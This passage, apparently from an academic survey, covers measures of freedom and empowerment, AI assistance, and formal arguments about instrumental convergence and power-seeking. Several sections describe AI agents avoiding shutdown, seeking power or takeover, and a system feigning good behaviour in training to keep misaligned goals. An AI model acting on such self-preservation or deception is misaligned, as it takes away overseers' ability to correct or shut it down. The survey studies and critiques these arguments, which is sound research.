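Pattanaik and Xu returned to the problem in 2000 with a rule that sorts options into groups of similar ones and counts the smallest number of groups needed. Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, found axioms that only this rule satisfies. The axioms keep the indifference between one-item menus but make the other two conditions depend on which options are similar. A drawback is that the rule doesn't allow for degrees of similarity.

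Richer rules need more detailed information about the options. The economist Martin Weitzman's method starts from a numerical distance between every two items. Nehring and Puppe assign values to attributes, such as being a train or being red, and add up the values of all the attributes found on the menu, counting each once. Bervoets and Gravel, who review both methods, doubt that such numbers exist in many cases. Biologists might agree that a chimpanzee and a bee differ more than a trout and a salmon do, but probably not that they differ exactly twice as much.

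Bervoets and Gravel's own rule needs only judgements about which of two pairs is more dissimilar. It ranks each menu by its most dissimilar pair and ignores everything else. The table applies these rules to the journey, with made-up attribute values of 3 for each kind of vehicle and 0.5 for each colour of car:

| Menu | Number of options | Groups of similar options | Total value of attributes | Most dissimilar pair |
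|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car, blue car | 2 | 1 | 4 | Two cars |
| Red car, train | 2 | 2 | 6.5 | Car and train |
| Red car, blue car, train | 3 | 2 | 7 | Car and train |

All three repairs rank the car and the train above the two cars. They differ on whether the blue car adds anything to the last menu. Bervoets and Gravel acknowledge that the rule based on the most dissimilar pair has a worse problem with larger menus. If walking and taking the train differ most, the rule ranks a choice between those two as high as a choice between walking, cycling, driving and taking the train. A robot that followed this rule could take away someone's bicycle and car without lowering its score. Bervoets and Gravel suggest breaking ties with the second most dissimilar pair, then the third, and so on.

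Klemisch-Ahlert places options in a space and compares the range they cover. In her ranking, a new option adds freedom only if it lies outside the convex hull of the others, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. If the options are train journeys that take one hour and three hours, a two-hour journey adds nothing, even if a traveller wants exactly two hours. Range can also conflict with number: journeys of 60, 61, 62 and 63 minutes offer more options than journeys of one and three hours, but cover a smaller range. Klemisch-Ahlert gives three ways to settle such conflicts: rank two sets only when number and range agree, rank by number and use range to break ties, or rank by range and use number to break ties.

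The range also depends on the choice of dimensions. Life expectancy is fairly easy to measure, but Klemisch-Ahlert cites the economist Wulf Gaertner's doubts about measuring achievements such as self-respect. A measure of pure diversity also gives a set of options a higher score for including unusual ones, even if they are bad. For example, adding starvation to a set of comfortable lives widens the range more than adding another comfortable life. To avoid this, a designer would have to consider the quality of the options, which would require the weights again.

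### When a system assists someone

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) applies Sen's and Nussbaum's ideas to AI systems. It starts with a person's resources, including money, information and any AI system she can use. What she can do with them depends on her own characteristics, such as eyesight or the ability to read English, and on the conditions of her society. For example, she can't read a book if she is illiterate, or use a public library if she has no way to get there. Together, these factors give her a set $Q$ of possible lives, each a bundle of functionings.

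London and Heidari don't measure freedom by the size of $Q$. They pick out two parts of it:

- Her real freedom, $Q^*$, contains the lives in which she is above a minimum level on every basic capability, such as those on Nussbaum's list.
- Her maximal life plans, $M$, contain the lives that no other life in $Q$ beats by her own considered values. Those values have several dimensions, and one life beats another only if it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one.

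Suppose a person in the hall cares about her career and her family, and the exits lead to the following lives:

| Exit | Career | Family | Is it in $M$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| C | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| D | 1 | 1 | No, since A, B and C all beat it |

An interaction with her is permissible only if it does not empty $Q^*$ and, for every life in $M$, leaves her some life that is at least as good on every dimension. If all four lives are above the minimum levels, a robot may close D. It may not close C without a replacement, even though C has the lowest total of the three, because neither A nor B is at least as good as C for both her family and her career. A designer who added the two scores together would miss this reason to keep C open.

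If A were best on both dimensions, $M$ would contain only A, and the robot could close all the other exits. In this respect, London and Heidari are closer to the view that only achieved ends count. But the first condition protects some options she would never use. If A meant working such long hours that she fell below a minimum level, and B was the only life above every minimum, the robot could not close B even if she was certain to choose A. London and Heidari want to distinguish people who overwork because they find it fulfilling from people who have no alternative, and closing B would erase that distinction.

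Meeting these conditions only makes an interaction permissible. London and Heidari call a benefit weak if it merely adds something to $Q$. A voice-controlled speaker lets its owner play music without reaching for a phone. This is a new option, but it does little to advance most people's life plans. A system truly assists someone only if it improves her real freedom or her maximal life plans. An AI system that plans rescue routes after an earthquake could improve survivors' real freedom, and one that helps a small business owner build a website could improve her maximal life plans.

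Assistance can also reduce the number of options. If the robot replaced A with a life that scored 5 for career and 1 for family, it would be assisting her even if it also closed D. Their formula is narrower than their description of it. They say that a new way of carrying out a life plan counts as assistance if it removes no alternatives, but the formula requires a life that beats one already in $M$. A fifth exit with scores of 3 and 1.5 would join $M$ without beating any of the others, so it would not qualify.

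Counting exits would miss several of the wrongs that London and Heidari discuss. In exploitation, someone may offer a poor person a new option on unfair terms, which she freely accepts, and she then has more options than before. In deception, a robot might leave every door unlocked but tell a person that door B is locked. A family might install a monitoring system to keep an older relative safe when she would rather have her privacy. London and Heidari count that as unjustified paternalism if the family has misjudged her values or could have asked her.

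London and Heidari accept paternalism in rare cases. A man absorbed in conversation jumps onto a downtown train, and his friend, who knows that he wants to go uptown, steps on after him and pulls him off. The friend is justified because she knows what he would choose, he does not know a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and being pulled off a train is a smaller burden than going the wrong way. London and Heidari warn that an AI system will often be wrong about what a person would choose, so designers should keep such interference to a minimum.

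London and Heidari intend the model as a shared vocabulary for designers and ethicists, and say that it is not currently meant for automation. It assumes that a person's values stay fixed and covers only the time of her interaction with the system. It also does not give an agent a single number to maximise, because A, B and C are all maximal and the model does not define how much career is worth how much family. Heitzig and Potham do construct such a number, based on the goals that people are able to attain.

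## Whether agents with ordinary goals would pursue options

Many researchers expect agents with ordinary goals to gather options, because money, energy and continued existence help with almost any goal, even though an agent that wants to reach exit A in a hall has no use for the other exits. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems would try to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and expected them in systems of any design unless somebody explicitly counteracted them.

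The usual form of the idea is Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. In 2012, he argued that some means would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue those means. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats two stock examples. An agent that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to survive, because it can't fetch coffee if it is dead. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, because it would probably make fewer paperclips with a different one.

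### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Goal realisation: certain things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

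Bostrom infers that agents would pursue certain means from the claim that those means would help them achieve their goals. Thorstad objects that agents have several goals at once. Money would help him with many of his own, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Most people want a salary, few rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks control over all of humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states. A state that seeks power need not destroy every competitor, since it may care at least a little about the welfare of people elsewhere.

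Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the instrumental convergence thesis depends on an account of what it means to promote a goal. For example, a fifth exit from the hall may not help someone who wants A.

### A copy inside a larger set

Turner and colleagues tried to prove part of the thesis for Markov decision processes. They describe what an agent can do from a state as a set of visit distributions. Each one lists, for a single policy, how often the agent will be in each state, with later visits discounted:

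$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent is in at step $t$ and a 0 for every other state. Multiplying each state's entry by its reward and adding up the results gives the policy's return.

At $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that stays in the hall makes 10 discounted visits to it, while an agent that leaves at once for A makes 1 visit to the hall and 9 to A. An agent starting in the hall can choose from five such lists of discounted visits, one for staying and one for each exit. An agent starting in G has only one list, with 10 visits to G.

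Swapping the labels "hall" and "G" turns G's only list into 10 visits to the hall, which is one of the hall's five lists. When this happens, Turner and colleagues say that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. The relabelling may swap as many pairs of states as necessary, but it must leave all other states unchanged.

The theorems are about what holds for "most" reward functions, in a special sense. Rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way produces a family of reward functions. The example has seven states (the start, the hall, G, and A to D), so seven different rewards can be arranged in 5,040 ways. A comparison holds for most reward functions if, in every such family, at least as many arrangements agree with it as reverse it.

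The proof pairs each arrangement that favours G with one that favours the hall. Suppose that, under some arrangement, going right to G is strictly better than going left to the hall. G's reward must then be higher than the hall's, since otherwise the agent could do at least as well by staying in the hall. Swapping those two rewards makes going left strictly better. No two arrangements favouring G share a partner, so they can't outnumber those favouring the hall.

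Turner and colleagues use this kind of argument for two main results:

- If one state's visit distributions contain a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions, at every discount factor. The same holds for most goal priors, whose probabilities can be rearranged in the same way.
- If the visit distributions that follow one action contain a copy of those that follow another, the first action is optimal at least as often. This requires that the agent can reach the states behind each action only by taking that action.

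"At least as often" can mean exactly as often. An agent whose discount factor $\gamma$ is 0 cares only about its next state, so it goes left in half of the 5,040 possible arrangements of seven different rewards and right in the other half. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the agent heads for the best of the six states where it can stay, so it goes left in 4,200 arrangements and right in 840.

The result also depends on which states can have rewards. The theorem applies only if the possible arrangements include some that put a reward on the hall. The hall could not be a goal in the earlier example, so the theorem does not cover the very impatient agent that went right.

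### Shutdown

In the main example that Turner and colleagues give, an agent can enter a left room, enter a right room or shut itself down, and it cannot undo its choice. The two states inside the right room are connected, and the agent can stay in either. In the left room it can stay in the lower state, but it can visit the upper one only by going back and forth. With independent rewards between 0 and 1, their formulas give the following values:

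| Position | What the agent can do from there | POWER, $\gamma = 0.5$ | POWER, $\gamma$ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Stay | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left room, lower state | Stay, or alternate between the two states | 0.611 | 0.583 |
| Right room, lower state | Stay, alternate, or move to the other state and stay | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Staying in one state looks the same as being shut down once the labels are swapped, so both rooms contain a copy of shutdown. The right room also contains a copy of the left room. Going right is therefore optimal at least as often as going left, and entering either room is optimal at least as often as shutting down.

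For a very patient agent, shutdown is best only if its reward is higher than those of the three other states where the agent can stay. If all four rewards are different, this is true for at most a quarter of the ways to assign them to the states. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, for any given state where an agent could stay forever, an agent that maximises average reward per step will end up elsewhere under most reward functions.

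That result applies equally to a robot idling at one particular spot in a room, since any single spot is unlikely to be the best one. But a robot can pass through that spot and move on, whereas it cannot leave shutdown, so agents that usually end up somewhere other than shutdown must usually avoid being shut down at all.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents with a discount factor close to 1 tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents. Their theorems also assume that the world is finite, that the agent can observe all of it, and that the agent's policy is optimal, which learned policies rarely are.

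### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality. They call a way of making decisions retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Their simplest case is a version of the game Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives and ends with a cherry or an apple. Three utilities can be arranged in six ways:

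| Death | Cherry | Apple | Choice of a utility-maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

For each arrangement that favours death, two others favour survival. In general, suppose $n$ rearrangements each turn every setting that leads to the smaller set into one that leads to the larger set, and no two of them produce the same setting. Then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller. The earlier theorems showed only that at least as many do.

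The result also covers agents that do not seek anything. An agent that picks one of the three endings at random survives two times out of three, although it has no reason to prefer surviving. The theorem is about how often settings lead to certain outcomes, and an outcome can be common even if the agent has no motive to bring it about.

The result also depends on whether one counts moves or the outcomes that follow them. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. When one counts moves, at least four times as many reward settings favour some other move as favour climbing down. But if the player would die without climbing down, most settings favour the ladder when one counts outcomes, because a living player can reach many more of them. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over final outcomes as both more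 useful and more worrying than retargetability over moves.

They expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable, because an agent can't pursue outcomes it never discovers. An early algorithm that never got out of the game's first room could not be redirected to a sword in a later room, however high the sword's reward. An algorithm that explored three more rooms could be redirected. If a key in the first room had a higher reward than the sword, swapping the two rewards would make the player leave the room to get the sword. This is an argument about how such algorithms should behave, and it was not tested by training agents with many different rewards.

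Designers do not choose rewards at random, however, and training shapes an agent's goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only the "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function under which the trained agent's behaviour during training was optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Getting the coin and reaching the end of the level were therefore both goals compatible with training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end instead of going to the coin.

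Krakovna and Kramar then place the trained agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Their argument has three steps:

1. Rearranging the rewards of states that the agent never visited does not change how well a goal fits the training.
2. Suppose some compatible goal makes shutdown optimal. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can reach and keep revisiting. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once but the other reward repeatedly, so with a high enough discount factor it now avoids shutdown.
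3. If there are $n$ such states, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ partners that favour carrying on. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals therefore avoid shutdown.

With nine such states, the share is at least 90%. A state counts only if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than one. If the agent first arrives at step 10 and then stays, the total is about 3.9 at $\gamma = 0.9$ but only 0.13 at $\gamma = 0.7$, so an impatient agent has fewer states to swap.

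Krakovna and Kramar convert a share of goals into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. They list this among the simplifying assumptions they would like others to test. It seems the most doubtful of them, because it implies that the agent learns nothing from training about the value of new states. The agent in CoinRun did misgeneralise, but it learned a simple goal that it could carry over to new levels, not an arbitrary set of rewards for places it had never seen.

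### Shutdown is not takeover

Thorstad has three objections to using the theorems as evidence of catastrophic risk. He calls the first "premise shifting". The theorems concern an agent that avoids shutdown, but the argument for catastrophe depends on an agent that seeks to disempower humanity. Avoiding shutdown would help an agent that already wanted to disempower humanity, but it does not show that the agent wants to. An agent can also seek POWER to benefit humanity or save the whales, since POWER is only the ability to achieve a range of goals.

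A defender could reply that people can close off an agent's options, so an agent that wants to keep them has a reason to disempower people. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives grounds for doubting this. Gallow finds that rationality biases even agents with random desires towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their desires as they are. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds such agents may tend to favour preserving options. But disempowering people may also close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. And an agent biased towards preserving its options need not be biased towards maximising the chance that they remain.

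Tarsney takes a middle position. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they will accept whatever any one of them proposes. Each friend has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. But when agents want different things and will not defer to one another, one agent can be sure of its outcome only if the others can't prevent it. Whether an agent that gathers options harms people therefore depends on how far its goals conflict with theirs, and none of the theorems model that conflict.

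### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection is that the supposed threat would be easy to remove. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. Once inside, the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave Dreamland. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of both rooms, so entering it is optimal at least as often as entering either room.

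The two rooms have four states between them, apart from the entrances. If Dreamland has 96 states and the agent can also stay in each state, a very patient agent would choose Dreamland in at least 96% of the arrangements of different rewards.

A defender of the counting argument must then choose between two answers. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers could deal with the threat by building one. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but he thinks it gives up the counting argument. If an agent values a large network no more than a single shutdown state, we can infer little about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

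The second answer may have fewer drawbacks than he suggests. A defender can count kinds of outcome instead of states, so that Dreamland and shutdown are each one kind and the rest of the world contains many. The argument then still works, but it depends on a judgement about which differences between outcomes matter to the agent. Measures of freedom needed the same judgement when ten doors led to slightly different versions of A.

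### How easily could the agent have had other values?

Thorstad's third objection is that rearranging an agent's values says little about how the agent will behave. He gives an example in the world with two rooms, with values of 0 for the start and the two entrances:

| Values | Shutdown | Left room | Right room | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | Shut down |
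| Shutdown swapped with a state on the right | 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 | Go right |
| Shutdown swapped with a state on the left | 2 | 3 and 2 | 1 and 1 | Go left |

The original agent will shut itself down, because it acts on its own values and not on rearrangements of them. The other rows matter only if training could easily have produced them instead. Thorstad gives the example of meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the road. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of bad arrangements without making him any more likely to have one of them.

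This seems to be his best objection, because it applies to every version of the count. Turner and colleagues anticipate part of it. They note that some arrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they reply that it may still be hard to find a reward that gives no incentive for bad behaviour.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2022)* gives a reason to think that training could reinforce misaligned goals. A system with such goals might behave well in training because it predicts that its supervisors would otherwise penalise it. Its good behaviour would earn a high reward, which would reinforce those goals, and after training it could seek power more directly. On this account, good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good values. The account assumes that the system already has broad misaligned goals and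 can tell when its training has ended.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith responds to the view that humans seek power only because evolution selected for it. He says the argument that AI systems might seek power rests on power being useful for pursuing objectives, whatever the agent's history, and not on an analogy with humans. But he also grants that it may not be very hard to train systems not to seek power in unintended ways, since designers can try to do this and evolution did not.

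### Evidence from language models

Thorstad's own evidence about trained systems is informal. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

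The answer counts against the idea that a capable system must take a badly worded goal literally, but it provides little evidence about what an agent would do partway through a long task with access to tools and a shutdown command. Thorstad acknowledges that a system with harmful goals would have a reason to hide them, so we should expect a harmless reply whether or not a system's goals are harmful.

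An experiment on shutdown avoidance would be more direct. It could give a language-model agent a task, announce a shutdown before the agent finishes and record whether the agent interferes. A high rate of interference would be evidence of goal pursuit in that setting. It would not show whether the agent wanted to survive, wanted to finish the task or had read its instructions as putting the task first. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown would help separate these explanations. A high rate also would not establish catastrophic goal pursuit, because disabling a script takes almost no effort, and a person who ignores a minor rule to finish a job may still refuse to hurt anyone. A low rate would be limited evidence too, since it would cover only the situations the experimenters thought to try.

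### When more power means more of everything

Tarsney asks how much we can predict about an agent when we know almost nothing about its goals. He models choices as finite decision trees that end in outcomes, and describes each position in a tree by its lotteries, meaning the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. His "random agent" maximises expected utility. Its utilities come from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance and excludes no range of utilities, but assigns zero probability to the agent valuing all outcomes equally.

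He considers four ways in which one position can give more power than another:

| The lotteries at the weaker position ... | How the random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| are some, but not all, of those at the stronger | The stronger position is more likely |
| lie wholly in the interior of the stronger set | The stronger position is practically certain |
| are some, but not all, of those at the stronger, after relabelling outcomes | The stronger position is at least as likely |
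| lie wholly in the interior of the stronger set, after relabelling outcomes | The stronger position is more likely |

A set lies in the interior of another if the larger set extends beyond it in every direction. More money might expand an agent's options in this way if it improved the agent's chances at whatever it tried to do. A random agent would then also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the money.

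Survival fits the first row. A dead agent has only one lottery available, which is whatever happens without it. If a living agent could bring about the same lottery by doing nothing, staying alive removes no options and usually adds some. Free information also fits, because the agent can ignore it and act as it would have without it.

Real choices rarely fit so neatly, since most actions close off something. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions can always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. With four possible outcomes, his proof compares two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome and the other three become equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to one half and leave the others at one sixth each. The best expected utility is as follows:

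| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Agents that are easy to please want protection against the worst outcome, while those that are hard to please want a better chance of the best one, so a single measure of options cannot match both preferences. An agent that maximised empowerment would choose the first position, which has an empowerment of 0.42 bits, over the second, which has 0.21. An agent that is easy to please would also choose the first. If utilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, average goal achievement is exactly 0.6 in both positions. Predicting which position an agent would choose therefore requires some knowledge of what its goals are like.

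Tarsney thinks this matters less if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent in his model would find that chance attractive, unless it already expected to do very well or the drawbacks of seeking power were large. The model predicts much less in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out options such as a quiet private life. He concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth, but does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

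### Options as means

In all these models, agents that gather options do so as a means to some other goal. Tarsney's agents value a position by the best lottery it offers. This is the economists' rule that a menu is worth as much as its best item. The agents know their own goals, which are random only to an observer.

Such an agent will therefore give up options when that helps it achieve its goal. In the world with two rooms, an agent whose highest reward lies in one state on the right goes there, stays and never visits the other. Thorstad's agent with the original values shuts down at its first move and loses every option it had. An agent rewarded for the number of states it can still reach would do neither. It would avoid shutdown however it valued the outcomes, because shutdown leaves it only one state.

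The Dreamland example shows the difference between the two kinds of agent most clearly. An agent that wanted to save the whales would have no reason to enter Dreamland, however many kinds of sheep-counting were possible there. An agent that maximised its empowerment, and could tell the 96 states apart, would have 6.58 bits of empowerment inside Dreamland and at most 1 bit in the right-hand room, so it would enter Dreamland and stay there.

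## Whether giving people more options raises what they achieve

If a few means serve almost any goal, an assistant that doesn't know what someone wants can still provide those means, or at least avoid interfering. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) base a design for assistants on this idea in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. They treat the ability to reach many future states as one of the most general of these means, but accept that such help may not suit a particular person.

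### Clearing a path without knowing where it leads

An assistant that infers goals can infer the wrong one. *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but the robot infers that she wants B and opens only that. A robot that raised her empowerment would open both B and C. Opening A or D as well would not raise it further, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

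Raising a person's empowerment also leaves more of the work to her. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot can carry her to the other end or move the objects so that she can walk. Du and colleagues think either may be appropriate, but only moving the objects leaves her as the main actor.

The approach also requires fewer assumptions about people. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues point out that the designer only needs to be able to identify the person's actions. An assistant that infers goals also needs a model of how those actions relate to what the person wants, and small errors in that model can lead the assistant to do harm.

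Du and colleagues compared the two approaches on a grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person. She headed for a goal cell but could not move the blocks. A robot could move them but did not know her goal. One version of the robot kept a list of candidate goals and updated their probabilities after each of her steps. Another tried to increase the number of different positions that she and the blocks could end up in. A trial counted as a failure if she had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. With the person in the centre and a block on each side of her, 100 trials gave these results:

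| What the robot knew or did | Goal reached | Average steps, failures left out |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Inferred the goal with every cell as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raised her empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knew the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

The robot that inferred goals failed when it put a block on top of the person's true goal. She then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new information, so the trial stalled. A robot that raised her empowerment would move the block, because this would give her another cell to step into.

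When the person started in a corner, every version succeeded at least 90% of the time, so the method mattered less. Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference is better when the list of candidate goals is short and correct, and empowerment is better when the list is long or wrong. They measured success by goals reached, not by options. But the task never required a trade-off between the two, because the person could still move to another cell after reaching one.

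### A bound on average reward

Myers and colleagues asked when raising a person's influence must also raise her reward. They used effective empowerment, which depends on what she actually does, instead of the most influence she could have. Over a whole run, it is

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $a_t$ is the person's action at step $t$, and $s^+$ is a state a random number of steps later. The delay is usually longer when $\gamma$ is closer to 1, and averages about ten steps at $\gamma = 0.9$. The assistant can raise the total by leading her to states where her actions make more difference, or by making her actions matter more in the state she is already in.

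They model the person as Boltzmann-rational, which means that she favours better actions without always taking the best one:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is her expected return after action $a$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly differences in value affect her choices. At $\beta = 0$ she acts at random. If one exit is worth 0.8 to her and another 0.3, she takes the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 2$ and 99% of the time at $\beta = 10$.

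Their Theorem 3.1 states that, for $\gamma$ close enough to 1,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

where $J$ is the person's reward averaged over the goal prior, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $e$ is about 2.72. The formula uses natural logarithms, so it measures information in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). For a person whose $\beta$ equals $e$, an effective empowerment of 0.25 would guarantee an average reward of at least 0.5.

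The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- **Rewards are spread uniformly over states.** Each possible goal divides a fixed amount of reward among the states, and every way of dividing it is equally likely. No state is more valuable than another on average.
- **Every state is reachable.** For some policy of the person and some policy of the assistant, every state has a positive chance of occurring.

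The proof connects influence to reward through the person's goal:

1. When the horizon is long enough, her distant future no longer depends on where she is now or what she does next. It depends only on her goal and on the assistant. Her current action can therefore carry information about that future only by revealing her goal.
2. Her actions reveal her goal only if the goal makes some actions better than others. If all actions were equally good under every goal, she would choose at random whatever she wanted.
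3. The information that her actions carry about her goal therefore limits how low her reward can be.

The third step seems to need more argument than Myers and colleagues give. Their lemma limits the information by the range of values the actions could have, but the theorem uses the average reward she obtains, which can be lower. Suppose her goal determines which of two actions is worth 1 and which is worth 0. At $\beta = 1$ she takes the right action 73% of the time, so her action carries 0.11 nats of information about her goal, but the formula in the proof allows only 0.07. The example shows that the step does not hold in general, but it does not refute the theorem, because these all-or-nothing goals do not meet the assumption of uniform rewards.

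### What the bound leaves open

Even if the bound holds, the assistant that gives a person the most empowerment may not give her the most reward. Suppose again that $\beta$ equals $e$. One assistant gives her an effective empowerment of 0.25 and another gives her 0.09, so the bound guarantees her a reward of at least 0.5 with the first and 0.3 with the second. Her actual rewards could be 0.5 with the first and 0.8 with the second, in which case a designer who chose by empowerment would pick the first assistant even though the person would get more reward with the second.

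The guarantee also gets weaker as $\beta$ rises. At $\beta = 10$, an effective empowerment of 0.25 guarantees a reward of only 0.14. A higher $\beta$ means that she chooses better, but also that she responds to smaller differences in value. She may then act very differently under different goals even when little is at stake, so the variety in her behaviour is weaker evidence that she gains much from it.

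The theorem also gives little reason to trust empowerment in tasks where success closes off options for good. The hall with four exits meets the assumption about reachable states as Myers and colleagues write it, since someone who chooses an exit at random could reach any of the outcomes. But the first step of the proof requires that the distant future not depend on what she does now, and in the hall it depends entirely on which exit she takes.

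The assumption about rewards excludes people whose goals are concentrated on a few states. To see why this matters, suppose a person returns to the hall every morning, so that no choice is permanent, and takes one exit a day. A robot has time to unlock either the exit to A or the exits to B, C and D. If the exit she wants is locked, she takes an open one at random. Over a single day, the results are:

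| | Only A is open | B, C and D are open |
|---|---|---|
| Her effective empowerment | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Her chance of success, all four goals equally likely | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Her chance of success, A at 0.7 and the others at 0.1 each | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A robot that maximises her effective empowerment unlocks B, C and D in both cases. This serves her well if the four goals are equally likely, but badly if she usually wants A. If she always wants A and never makes a mistake, her effective empowerment is 0 whether A is open or every exit is locked, so the robot has no reason to let her through.

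Myers and colleagues say that other goal priors would need a correction term that favours the states people are more likely to want. To calculate this term, a designer would need the information about goals that the method is supposed to do without. Effective empowerment does use some information from a person's behaviour, because it excludes states she never visits. But in this example she visits B, C and D mainly because the exit to A is locked.

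Other objections concern what the measure leaves out. Heitzig and Potham argue that work based on channel capacity does not account for people's limited rationality, whether they attain their goals, or how to combine several people's interests. The Boltzmann model partly addresses limited rationality, but it covers only one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) shows that raising one user's empowerment can lower a bystander's.

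### How far ahead the helper looks

The experiment that Cannell cited shows how much can depend on the number of steps ahead a helper looks when it counts someone's options. Franzmeyer and colleagues used a simulated "leader" that had already learned to fetch an apple, and a helper that had no information about the apple. They rewarded the helper for how much choice the leader had, measured in three ways: the number of states the leader might be in after $n$ steps, the entropy of its state after $n$ steps, and the entropy of its next action.

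These measures are easier to estimate than empowerment because the helper can learn them by watching, without a simulator or any knowledge of the leader's possible actions. But the two entropy measures count unpredictability as choice, so a leader whose lift went to a random floor would still score well.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested a helper agent in two grids, each containing a leader and an apple. In the first, a door separated the leader from the apple, and only the helper could hold it open. In the second, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, so the leader could reach it alone unless the helper got in the way. They tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. At the higher discount factor, a helper with a long horizon let the leader reach the apple in both grids, but one with a short horizon permanently blocked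 the entrance to the corridor.

The corridor offered few choices within a short distance, so a short-sighted helper increased its score by keeping the leader out. Within 12 steps, the leader could reach the whole grid from anywhere, so when the helper looked that far ahead, the leader's entering the corridor did not lower the score. Blocking the corridor did lower it, because some cells were then out of reach. Looking further ahead probably worked only because the leader could walk out again. If the corridor had locked behind the leader, a longer horizon would have made entering look worse, because the helper would have counted even more lost states.

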